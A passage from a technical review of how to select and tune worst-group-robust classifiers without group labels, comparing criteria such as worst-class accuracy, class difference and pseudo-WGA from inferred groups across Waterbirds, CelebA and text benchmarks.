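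Users who suspect a strong shortcut in every class can't rely on class accuracies from a random validation set. Class accuracies are more informative, even without group labels, on new validation data from a source where the shortcut is weaker, such as another hospital.

### A small loss among poor candidates

Selection loss depends only on the candidates a user has trained. When worst-class accuracy was the selection criterion, WGA on CelebA in the benchmark was 48.3% for JTT, 57.6% for ERM, and 74.1% for drawing training examples equally often from each class. These differences between methods are much larger than the five points lost by choosing when to stop training on CelebA.

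The range of settings searched probably explains JTT's result. Yang and colleagues trained the identification model for between 20% and 80% of 30,000 steps, which is at least 2.4 epochs on CelebA with their batch sizes. Liu and colleagues used one epoch. The search also didn't vary weight decay, although Liu and colleagues link JTT's results to strong regularization. On Waterbirds, even selecting by test WGA gave JTT only 72.0%, compared with the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported, so a better selection criterion would not have closed the gap.

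### Stopping at the smallest class difference

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, proposed the class difference as a way to tune and stop training without group labels. They developed it for BAM (short for bias amplification), a two-stage method similar to JTT. BAM gives each training example its own adjustable vector $b_i$, which it adds to the network's output during the first stage:

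$$\min_{\theta,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\ y_i\big).$$

All the vectors start at zero. If an example is hard for the network, training can fit its label through $b_i$ instead, so the network learns less from it. This should keep the network dependent on the shortcut for longer. After $T$ epochs, BAM discards the vectors and collects the examples the network misclassifies. It then continues training the same network with each of these examples repeated $\mu$ times, and keeps the model from the epoch with the smallest class difference on the validation set.

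The rule is based on the idea that a robust model should have similar accuracy in all groups. If no two groups differ in accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$, the class difference can't exceed $\varepsilon$. But a small class difference doesn't guarantee small differences between groups, as the background-only classifier shows.

Li and colleagues tuned both BAM and JTT by validation WGA and by class difference. The table shows test WGA over three seeds.

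| Method and criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, validation WGA | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| JTT, validation WGA | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT, class difference | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

Without group labels, both methods scored a little over three points lower on CelebA and less than two points lower on the other datasets. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by average accuracy, it reached only 40.6% on CelebA.

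JTT's 75.4% on CelebA is also 27 points above its result in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues searched a much narrower range, trying only one or two epochs for the first stage and fixing the weight decay at 0.1. They largely followed the settings of Liu and colleagues, who had used group labels to find them. The comparison therefore shows how well the class difference can work once someone has already narrowed the search to good settings, an advantage that a user with a new dataset doesn't have.

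The rule also needed a correction on Waterbirds because, after about 30 epochs, the class difference sometimes fluctuated abnormally and the network was no longer learning anything useful. Li and colleagues ignored any epoch at which the class difference had changed by more than 10 points from the previous epoch. Worst-class accuracy is safer in this respect because a useless network scores badly on it.

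They also compared the rule with tuning on a small number of group labels. Tuning BAM on Waterbirds by WGA gave 86.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, 88.4% with a tenth and 89.1% with a fifth. Tuning by class difference on the full validation set, with no group labels, also gave 89.1%. This suggests that 1,199 class labels can be as useful for tuning as about 240 group labels, though only because someone had already balanced the backgrounds in that set.

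The rule did better in a further set of 108 experiments than in the counterexamples. Li and colleagues built new versions of Waterbirds and a dataset of cars and trucks, varying the class and group sizes. They split the data at random, so the validation sets had about the same mix as the training sets. In some versions, the classes were equal in size and each contained a group with as little as 10% of its examples. In every experiment, WGA tended to be higher where the class difference was lower.

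All these candidates came from BAM, whose second stage repeats the examples that a shortcut gets wrong, so they are unlikely to include a network that relies entirely on the background. The experiments therefore support using the class difference to decide when to stop training with a robust method, but give weaker evidence for using it to choose between that method and ERM. In the versions with equal classes, the smallest groups also made up a larger share of their classes than blond men do in CelebA.

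### Criteria used in later papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report results without group labels, but few test worst-class accuracy as a selection criterion. Ye and colleagues use it for Evidential Alignment when group labels are unavailable, fitting the last layer on one half of the validation set and selecting on the other. WGA was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments, higher on all four than BAM with the class difference. Selecting by worst-class accuracy can therefore lead to strong models, though these results don't separate the benefit of the criterion from that of the training method.

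*NeuronTune* (2025) retrains the last layer after switching off features that seem to cause mistakes, and introduces a different criterion that also needs only class labels. For each class $y$ and feature $m$, it compares the feature's median value on misclassified and correctly classified examples, then adds up the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{SFit}=\sum_{m}\sum_{y}\left|\,\mathrm{median}^{\text{wrong}}_{m,y}-\mathrm{median}^{\text{right}}_{m,y}\right| .$$

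A high score is supposed to mean that features linked to mistakes are easy to distinguish from useful ones, and a low score suggests memorization. With this criterion, *NeuronTune* reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA when it retrained on the training set. However, a very accurate model makes few mistakes in some classes, which makes the medians noisy.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one assigns an image to the class with the nearest learned reference point, and a penalty discourages similar reference points. Under the heading "without subgroup annotations", the paper lists a WGA of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 81.9% on CelebA, compared with 89.0% and 73.7% for DFR.

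The DFR results come from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, who selected models by worst-class accuracy. To and colleagues say they tuned and selected their own models by validation WGA, which requires group labels. If they did so for these results too, the comparison favours the new method. The criterion probably made little difference on Waterbirds, because WGA changed by less than one point across the values they tried for each of the method's two main settings. They didn't run that test on CelebA.

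The table shows which criterion each of these papers and four earlier ones used. None of the methods needs group labels for the training set.

| Work | Selection criterion | Group labels needed to select |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Worst-class accuracy | No |
| *NeuronTune* | Difference between features on right and wrong predictions | No |
| Jo and colleagues, version without group labels | Average accuracy | No |
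| *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* | WGA over inferred groups | No |
| To and colleagues | Validation WGA | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Validation WGA after refitting the last layer | Yes |
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | WGA | Yes |

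## Choosing with inferred groups

Class labels alone can't separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, but a network's features and mistakes often can. A user without group labels can therefore guess the groups of the validation examples and choose a model by its accuracy on those:

1. Split each class of the validation set into inferred groups, usually with the help of a network trained on the class labels.
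2. Measure each candidate's accuracy on every inferred group and take the lowest.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

The score in step 2 is the pseudo-WGA. With $\hat V_g$ for the validation examples in inferred group $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{pWGA}(\theta)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|\hat V_g|}\sum_{i\in\hat V_g}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_\theta(x_i)=y_i].$$

Like true WGA, pseudo-WGA can't exceed worst-class accuracy when the inferred groups subdivide the classes. If the groups were random subsets of their classes, each would have about the same mix of examples as its whole class, and pseudo-WGA would nearly equal worst-class accuracy. Inferring groups only helps if the spurious attribute is more common in some groups than in others.

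Most papers use inferred groups both to train and to choose the model, so only a few results isolate their effect on model selection.

### Clusters of similar features

GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) trains an ERM network, clusters the examples by that network's features, and trains a second network with group DRO on the clusters. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the worst validation cluster. This should work if images with the same spurious attribute have similar features. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* lists GEORGE's worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO with true groups.

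GEORGE also depends on group labels indirectly. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues point out in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) that GEORGE's hyperparameters came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had tuned them for group DRO with true validation groups.

Their own method, GramClust, clusters images by visual style. They train VGG-19, an older image network, for one epoch and take its activations $\phi(x)$ at one layer. These form a table with a row for each of $M$ positions in the image and a column for each feature. The Gram matrix

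$$G(x)=\frac{1}{M}\,\phi(x)^\top\phi(x)$$

records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the image. It captures textures and colours but not layout, so GramClust suits spurious attributes that affect an image's overall look, such as a background of water or forest. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the training images into two clusters, and the same clusters divide the validation set. Cluster and class together give four inferred groups.

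On the Waterbirds validation set, the clusters matched the labeled backgrounds for 93.4% of images. Some mismatches were ambiguous images, such as scenes labeled as water but full of vegetation, so the background labels aren't perfect either.

Roburin and colleagues trained group DRO on the inferred groups with two sets of hyperparameters. They chose one set by pseudo-WGA and took the other from Sagawa and colleagues. The table shows test WGA.

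| Dataset | Chosen with inferred groups | Taken from Sagawa and colleagues (true groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.3% ± 1.1 | 85.3% ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 80.3% ± 1.9 | 77.9% ± 2.2 |

On Waterbirds, the inferred groups led to the same learning rate and weight decay as the true groups. On CelebA, they led to a weaker weight decay and a slightly better result. That comparison favours the inferred groups, because Sagawa and colleagues had tuned their values for training on true groups, and Roburin and colleagues didn't retune them for GramClust.

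The features used for clustering mattered much more. With the same training settings, clustering on the final features of a ResNet-50 gave a WGA of 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 77.9% for Gram matrices. Roburin and colleagues compared VGG-19 layers by how well the resulting clusters matched the true attribute, a comparison that a user without group labels can't make.

### Mistakes of a biased model

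JTT treats the mistakes of a briefly trained network as a stand-in for the small groups in the training set. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, extend this idea to the validation set. Their poster, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, gives the steps:

1. Train networks with various hyperparameters for one epoch each.
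2. Keep the hyperparameters with the highest average validation accuracy. Average accuracy favours models that rely on the shortcut, which is exactly what this step needs.
3. Train $K$ biased networks this way. For each of them, the validation examples it gets wrong form the minority of their class.
4. Train the robust candidates and keep the one with the highest WGA, averaged over the $K$ sets of inferred groups $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K$:

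$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{WGA}(\theta;\hat V_k).$$

Averaging gives more weight to examples that several biased networks misclassify, and Bardenhagen and colleagues found that it made the choice of stopping epoch more reliable. The procedure assumes that networks learn the shortcut first. If they don't, the images misclassified after one epoch are mostly simply difficult ones.

Tsirigotis and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA for this procedure. JTT, which also trains on mistakes, reached 86.7% and 81.1% when models were chosen using true group labels. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gaps of about eight and two points are only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost without those labels.

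#### Cross-mistakes

XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, pushes networks further towards the shortcut. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, split the training set at random into two halves and train one of two twin networks on each. During training, each twin also classifies the half that it isn't learning from. If it predicts a class with probability $p$, that class replaces the example's label with probability

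$$\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. If one twin confidently takes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the other twin will probably have to learn it as a landbird, which teaches it to go by the background. After training, every training or validation example that at least one twin gets wrong joins the minority of its class.

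On Waterbirds, almost all the labels that changed were in the two smallest groups. XRM assumes that confident mistakes on new examples come from the shortcut, but wrong class labels can also cause them.

Pezeshki and colleagues also used XRM's groups to choose among ERM models. ERM doesn't use groups in training, so any differences come from selection. The table shows mean test WGA over ten runs. The first column of numbers uses the classes as groups, so its selection criterion is worst-class accuracy.

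| Dataset | Class labels | True groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 74.0% | 64.7% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Mean over all seven datasets | 58.3% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

Choosing models with XRM's inferred groups worked clearly better than choosing with class labels on CelebA and MetaShift, made no difference on Waterbirds, and worked worse than using either class labels or true groups on CivilComments. On average, XRM's groups gave most of the benefit of true groups, but that benefit was only 2.5 points because none of the ERM candidates were very robust.

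Pezeshki and colleagues used XRM's inferred groups both to train group DRO and to select models. Mean WGA on the four standard datasets was 80.4%, compared with 80.5% when they used true groups for both.

### Environments from a finished model

EVaLS, the method of Ghaznavi and colleagues, starts from a trained ERM network and half of the validation set. It takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples from each class in that half and refits the last layer on them. It uses the other half to choose $k$ and the regularization strength.

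To divide this second half into groups, Ghaznavi and colleagues use EIIL. It gives each example a probability $q_i$ of belonging to an environment, meaning a part of the data with its own distribution, and adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\left\|\nabla_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)\right\|\quad\text{at } w=1.$$

Here $f(x_i)$ are the network's scores, and $w$ scales all of them up or down. A large gradient means the network is much too confident or not confident enough in that environment. It will probably be too confident where the shortcut fails. Splitting the two environments by class gives the inferred groups, and the selection criterion is the lowest accuracy among them.

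This only works if the shortcut strongly affects the network's output. Among waterbirds, the share on land differed by 50.5 percentage points between the two environments, and among blond people in CelebA, the share of men differed by 14.1 points. In the smaller class of CivilComments, the difference was 0.8 points, and in two of MultiNLI's three classes it was below two points. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore consider both text datasets unsuitable for EVaLS.

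The table shows test WGA for three methods that retrain the last layer. For EVaLS, the two columns differ only in the groups used for selection.

| Method | Dataset | Inferred validation groups | True validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaLS | Waterbirds | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 89.4% ± 0.3 |
| EVaLS | CelebA | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 84.6% ± 1.6 |
| EVaLS | UrbanCars | 82.1% ± 0.9 | 83.5% ± 1.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Waterbirds | 92.2% | 92.9% |
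| Deep feature reweighting | CelebA | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Waterbirds | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | CelebA | 72.5% | 82.0% |

EVaLS lost almost nothing without true groups, but automatic feature reweighting lost eight to ten points. Differences in set-up may explain part of the latter's loss, because its results with true groups come from an earlier paper. A poor choice of settings also matters less for EVaLS. On Waterbirds, its best and worst settings differed by only about 10 points of validation WGA, so even a mediocre criterion would pick a decent model. Deep feature reweighting still fits its last layer on true group labels in both columns.

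How EVaLS infers the groups can matter more than any of this. Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced EIIL with two simpler rules and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Inferred minority of each class | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL's environments | 88.4% ± 3.1 | 85.3% ± 0.4 | 82.1% ± 0.9 |
| Mistakes of the ERM network | 82.1% ± 1.2 | 48.4% ± 11.6 | 79.2% ± 2.9 |
| Mistakes of the same network with a random last layer | 88.7% ± 1.0 | 78.1% ± 5.1 | 82.4% ± 3.2 |

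On CelebA, splitting by the ERM network's mistakes lowered WGA by 37 points, to about the level of ERM. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that some of a trained network's mistakes are on corrupted or mislabelled images, and a model that does well on those isn't necessarily robust. A random last layer did surprisingly well, which suggests that images with the same attribute are close together in the network's features, though the result depends on which random weights are drawn.

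#### When the true labels are incomplete

Inferred groups have an advantage when the user knows about only one of several spurious attributes. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset of vehicles and animals in which a second picture below the main one has two spurious attributes, style and colour. They labelled only the style, then measured test WGA over groups defined by both. When colour matched the class for 95% of images, EVaLS reached 51.2% with inferred groups and 48.5% with style labels. Inferred groups also did better at 90% and 85%, but the differences were within the variation between three runs.

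### A biased network on self-supervised features

A fully trained network's mistakes may reveal little about the shortcut. uLA, a method from Tsirigotis and colleagues, avoids this problem by limiting what the biased network can learn. They train its features by self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels and teaches a network to match altered versions of the same image. Then they freeze the features and fit a linear classifier to the class labels. For Waterbirds, they instead start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

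Let $b_i$ be the class that this linear classifier predicts for example $i$. Examples that share a true class $y$ and a predicted class $b$ form an inferred group. With two classes, the selection criterion is the lowest of the four group accuracies. With ten classes there are 100 groups, and Tsirigotis and colleagues use the mean group accuracy instead.

They assume that a linear classifier on such features learns the spurious attribute more easily than the class. They tested this by training linear classifiers to predict each one and measuring accuracy with all groups weighted equally. On CelebA, accuracy was 90.6% for gender (the spurious attribute) and 75.4% for hair colour (the class). On a set of coloured digits, it was 96.0% for colour and 27.0% for the digit.

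uLA also uses the biased network to train the main network. For each training image, it adds $\eta\log\hat p(y\mid b)$ to the main network's score for class $y$, where $\hat p(y\mid b)$ is how often that class occurs among training images with the biased prediction $b$. This term supplies the shortcut's information, so the main network has to learn the rest. At test time, uLA leaves the term out.

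Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% ± 1.5 on Waterbirds and 86.5% ± 3.7 on CelebA. The closest comparison that uses true validation groups is LC, an earlier method that adjusts the scores in a similar way. It reached 90.5% on Waterbirds and 88.1% on CelebA.

Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested whether the self-supervised features improve selection. They ran the same hyperparameter search with two versions of the biased network on a set of small photographs, with ten kinds of added noise as the spurious attribute. The correlation between the criterion and test accuracy averaged over the true groups was 0.82 with self-supervised features and 0.69 with ordinary supervised training, though the 95% intervals overlap slightly. When a supervised network fits the training set completely, the criterion becomes nearly the same as ordinary validation accuracy.

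Inferring groups cannot help with a group that is absent from the validation data. In another experiment, models had to recognize the shape of an object held by a robot arm, with half of the combinations of shape and colour missing from both training and validation data. Group DRO with true labels averaged 46.0% over all combinations, and uLA averaged 80.5%. Tsirigotis and colleagues credit uLA's gain to the self-supervised features, not to the inferred groups.

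### A tree of easy and hard examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) builds the inferred groups into the classifier, which the paper calls a neural classification tree. In the first round, the network trains for one to three epochs. Training examples that it classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch of their class, and the others go to a "hard" branch. In the second round, the network learns to predict the branch as well as the class. A third round can split each branch again.

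The method depends on networks learning the shortcut first. On Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch, while 92% of the landbirds on land stayed in the easy one. On CelebA, 73% of blond men went to the hard blond branch.

To compute pseudo-WGA, the paper groups validation examples by the second-round branch the tree predicts for them and takes the lowest group accuracy. It uses second-round branches even for deeper trees, to keep the groups large. The paper uses this score to choose the checkpoint, the hyperparameters and the number of rounds.

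#### The stopping rule

A third round gives the tree more branches but doesn't always improve it. The tree from round $t$ replaces the earlier one only if

$$\mathrm{pWGA}^{(t)}\ \ge\ p^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $p^\star$ is the highest pseudo-WGA from earlier rounds and $n_{\text{worst}}$ the number of validation examples in the worst group. If $p^\star$ is 82% and the worst group has 100 examples, the margin is 7.5 points, so a tree that scores 75% still passes. If the new tree fails the test, training stops and the tree with the highest pseudo-WGA wins. The paper calls the margin a Wilson tolerance, but the formula is that of the simpler Wald interval.

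#### How well pseudo-WGA follows true WGA

The paper measured the rank correlation between validation pseudo-WGA and true WGA on held-out data during training. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the checkpoints identically. The last three columns show test WGA. UMNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 when the training set contains very few eights.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Two rounds | Three rounds | Chosen by the rule |
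|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 86.1% | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| UMNIST | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

On a fifth dataset, which consists of skin images, the correlation was 0.71. The rule avoided the weaker third round on CelebA in four of five runs, but always stopping after two rounds would have given almost the same WGA on all four datasets in the table.

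UMNIST is the weak case because it has hardly any shortcut. ERM already has a WGA of 93.9%, so the first round classifies many of the eights correctly and puts them in the easy branch. The hard branch then no longer matches the small group. The paper cites the final WGA of 93.7% as a sign that the criterion works despite such errors, but that is no better than ERM.

Because the predicted branch determines the predicted class, grouping by it also makes pseudo-WGA measure precision rather than the share of a group's members that the model classifies correctly. Precision is often low for a rare class such as blond hair, which probably explains why pseudo-WGA on CelebA averaged 70% after two rounds while test WGA was 86%.

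### How mislabelled members shrink the gap

Inferred groups always contain some examples that don't belong there. Let $\pi$ be the share of an inferred small group that really belongs to it, and suppose the rest come from the large group of the same class. If two candidates differ in accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{small}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{large}}$ on the true groups, the difference on the inferred group is on average

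$$\pi\,\Delta_{\text{small}}+(1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{large}} .$$

In this invented example, candidate A recognizes 60% of waterbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water. Candidate B recognizes 85% and 93%.

| True waterbirds on land in the inferred group | A | B | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | 85.0% | 25.0 |
| 80% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 19.2 |
| 50% | 78.5% | 89.0% | 10.5 |
| 20% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 1.8 |
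| 10% | 93.3% | 92.2% | −1.1 |

Below about 14%, the criterion picks the wrong candidate.

The share $\pi$ depends on the mix of groups as well as on the error rate. Suppose the inference assigns 10% of each group to the wrong group. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so 90% of the inferred small group is correct and B leads by 22 points. In a random sample of the training data, only about 13 of 266 waterbirds would be on land. The inferred group would then contain 12 of those and 25 waterbirds on water, and B's lead would shrink to about five points, which is no larger than the standard error of a single candidate's accuracy on 37 images. Inferred groups therefore look more useful on balanced validation sets than they would be on data with a natural mix.

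In CelebA, the inferred groups naturally mix men and women. The easy blond branch of the classification tree contained 74% of blond women. If the other 26% went to the hard blond branch, men would make up only about 15% of the people there, even though that branch received most of the blond men.

Real errors are also less random than in this calculation. The members an inference method misses are often ones the biased network classifies correctly, so the inferred group contains the hardest members of the true group.

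Wrong group labels do similar damage in training. *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* shows, in theory and experiments, that these errors harm last-layer retraining that discards or reweights examples by group.

A model can even do well on the inferred groups but badly on the true ones, and the validation scores would not reveal the problem. When Pezeshki and colleagues balanced CivilComments by discarding examples, training and selecting with XRM's groups gave a WGA of 44.6% on the true groups, compared with 65.4% with only class labels and 71.1% with true groups. The same problem occurred on CelebA with the models that EVaLS selected using the ERM network's mistakes.

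### Circular selection

Every inference method has its own settings, such as the number of clusters or how long the biased network trains. If these are also chosen by pseudo-WGA, the candidates' scores are not comparable, because changing the settings can change the groups on which the scores are computed.

On a validation set with equally many waterbirds on each background, candidate A from the example above has a pseudo-WGA of 60% if the groups are inferred correctly. If the groups are assigned by coin toss, its pseudo-WGA is about 78.5%, which is its accuracy on all waterbirds. Searching over both model and inference settings for the highest pseudo-WGA therefore favours inference settings that produce uninformative groups.

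Tsirigotis and colleagues run such a search. Each trial trains its own biased network and computes the criterion on that network's groups. On Waterbirds, the search chose 50 training steps for the linear classifier, the shortest option available. The classifier may rely most on the background at that point, or its groups may be less informative and therefore easier, and the criterion can't distinguish between the two. The resulting WGA was 86.1%, so circularity didn't lead to a bad choice there. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* also tunes by its own pseudo-WGA, with 50 to 100 trials per dataset, and each trial produces a different tree with different groups.

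A related mistake is to infer the groups from one of the candidate models. If the inferred minority group consists of one model's mistakes, that model has 0% accuracy on it by construction, however good the model is.

Two of the methods use a separate criterion to choose their inference settings, and fix the inferred groups before comparing candidate robust models. Bardenhagen and colleagues use average accuracy after one epoch. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins with the most replaced labels at the end of training, a count that was strongly related to final worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A user with even a few true group labels can instead compare the inferred groups with those labels.

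It also helps to infer groups in two or three ways and check whether the same candidate wins each time. The result can depend heavily on how the groups are inferred, as the 37-point gap on CelebA between splitting by EIIL and splitting by mistakes shows.

### What the data can't reveal

No algorithm can always find the right groups. In their 2022 work on a method called ZIN, Lin and colleagues proved that learning to ignore spurious features without environment labels is impossible in general. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with two datasets of coloured digits, one where colour is the shortcut and one where shape is. In both, the digit's shape agrees with the class label for 75% of training images and its colour for 85%, so these rates can't be used to tell which feature is the shortcut.

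| | Colour is the shortcut | Shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label, training | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label, training | 85% | 85% |
| Shape agrees with the label, test | 75% | 10% |
| Colour agrees with the label, test | 10% | 85% |
| Test accuracy of ERM | 37% | 85% |
| Test accuracy of group DRO with XRM's groups | 71% | 57% |

Environment labels would distinguish the two datasets. The training data for each combine two environments. In the first dataset, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. When the environments are pooled without their labels, the two training sets look the same.

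The same is true of a validation set drawn from the pooled data. Any criterion that uses only images and class labels must make the same choice in both cases. Selecting XRM gives a selection loss of 28 points when shape is the shortcut, and selecting ERM gives a loss of 34 points when colour is the shortcut.

In formal terms, the inferred environments $E$ should satisfy

$$Y\perp E\mid X_{\text{core}},$$

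which means that once the core features are known, the environment gives no further information about the class. Checking this condition requires knowing the core features, which is what the user was trying to find out.

All the methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes assume that the shortcut is the feature networks learn most easily. Networks learn the colour of a digit sooner than its shape, so XRM helps when the class should depend on shape but does harm when it should depend on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM for problems where the fastest-learned feature is the one to ignore. This assumption holds fairly well on Waterbirds and CelebA, but those datasets became benchmarks because ordinary training fails on them.

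Ghaznavi and colleagues answer that EVaLS starts from what a particular network has learned to rely on and reduces that reliance, rather than trying to identify spurious attributes from data alone. This aim is more modest, but it leaves open whether the network was wrong to rely on the feature.

Someone who understands the task can often judge whether inferred groups are suitable for model selection by looking at examples. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs without group labels. The planes that the twins classified correctly were typically in blue skies and the deer on green landscapes, while the misclassified ones had less typical surroundings. A user can conclude from this that the inferred groups reflect the background, which shouldn't decide the class, and use them for selection. If the hard examples are instead blurred or mislabelled, a high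 pseudo-WGA is not a reason to prefer a model.

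## Methods that leave little or nothing to tune

Every selection criterion that doesn't use group labels sometimes picks a bad model. Some researchers have therefore designed methods with fixed settings, which leaves no candidate models to choose among.

### Clustering loss histories

Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, trains a network twice, as JTT does, but has neither of JTT's two settings. It works in four steps:

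1. Train a helper network with ERM and record the loss of every training example throughout training. Example $i$ then has a loss history $h_i=(\ell_{i,1},\dots,\ell_{i,T})$.
2. Split each class into two clusters of examples with similar histories, using k-means.
3. Add random copies of examples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other one.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged training set.

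A bird on the wrong background typically keeps a high loss long after the network has learned the easy images. JTT uses the network's errors from a single epoch, so that epoch has to be chosen well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the share of bias-conflicting examples a network gets wrong falls quickly during training, and at different rates on Waterbirds and CelebA. A loss history includes the losses from early epochs, and a few more epochs with losses near zero barely change the distances between histories, so the helper's stopping point matters much less. The upsampling factor $\lambda$ is also unnecessary, because the cluster sizes determine how many copies to add.

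The table compares TAB with three methods from the same study. The "best" columns give the approximate test WGA of each method's best setting, calculated from its price of unawareness.

| Method | Waterbirds, selected by average accuracy | Waterbirds, best | CelebA, selected by average accuracy | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 46.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| LfF | 51.1% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 67.2% |
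| JTT | 44.5% | 60.5% | 37.8% | 47.1% |
| TAB | 55.9% | Only one setting | 40.0% | Only one setting |

When models are selected by average accuracy, TAB is the best of the four on Waterbirds and ties with LfF on CelebA. TAB's price of unawareness is 1 only because it has a single candidate. LfF and JTT had settings that beat TAB on both datasets, and on CelebA even their averages over all settings were higher than TAB's result (45.6% for LfF and 41.1% for JTT).

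TAB's weak result on CelebA probably has to do with class imbalance. TAB leaves each class with twice as many examples as its larger cluster. If the smaller clusters are small, every class roughly doubles in size, and blond people still make up about 15% of the data. Seo and Han's threshold experiment showed that much of the failure on blond men comes from predicting blond hair too rarely, and TAB does little to correct that.

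The clusters are far from perfect, since the smaller ones contained only about 41% of the bias-conflicting training examples on both datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that upsampling raised the share of such examples from 5.0% to 66.5% on Waterbirds and from 0.8% to 9.4% on CelebA. The 66.5% presumably refers only to the upsampled half of the new training set. It can't refer to the whole set, because the other half consists of the larger clusters, where birds on the wrong background are rare.

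A user without group labels may not know whether the data has a shortcut, so a method's performance on data without one also matters. On a dataset of 200 bird species with no known spurious attribute, TAB had an average accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ERM and 69.9% for JTT.

#### Training time

TAB trains two networks, the second on up to twice as many examples, so a run on coloured handwritten digits took up to 2.5 times as long as an ERM run. JTT's full search over 25 hyperparameter combinations took 14.8 times as long as TAB.

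How much time TAB saves depends on the competing method and its grid. MaskTune's full search took only 1.14 times as long as TAB, because each MaskTune setting needs one extra epoch of training. TAB also reuses the learning rate and weight decay selected for ERM. On Waterbirds and CelebA, finding those values took 24 training runs (eight combinations with three seeds each), and a user with a new dataset would have to repeat that search.

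### Predictions that flip under a blur

Kumar's method, from August 2026, also finds bias-conflicting examples after training, but it doesn't need the loss history. It assumes that a fully trained network classifies most birds by a shared rule based on the background and memorizes the exceptions from small details. A disturbance that removes small details should therefore change the prediction mainly for the exceptions.

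For each training image $x_i$, the method compares the network's prediction before and after a fixed disturbance $T$:

$$s_i=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(T(x_i))\neq\hat y(x_i)\big].$$

Kumar used a Gaussian blur with a kernel 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image width. Detection requires only two passes of each image through the trained network. On Waterbirds, the class and the value of $s_i$ define four inferred groups. A second network is then trained from the original starting point, with each group sampled equally often.

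The table's counts of flipped images are calculated from the reported percentages. The last column is also calculated, and shows how often each background appears within a class in the second network's input.

| Group | Training images | Predictions that flip | Share of class, original data | Share of class, after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 256 | 95% | 82% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 130 | 5% | 18% |
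| Waterbird on land | 56 | 39 | 5% | 26% |
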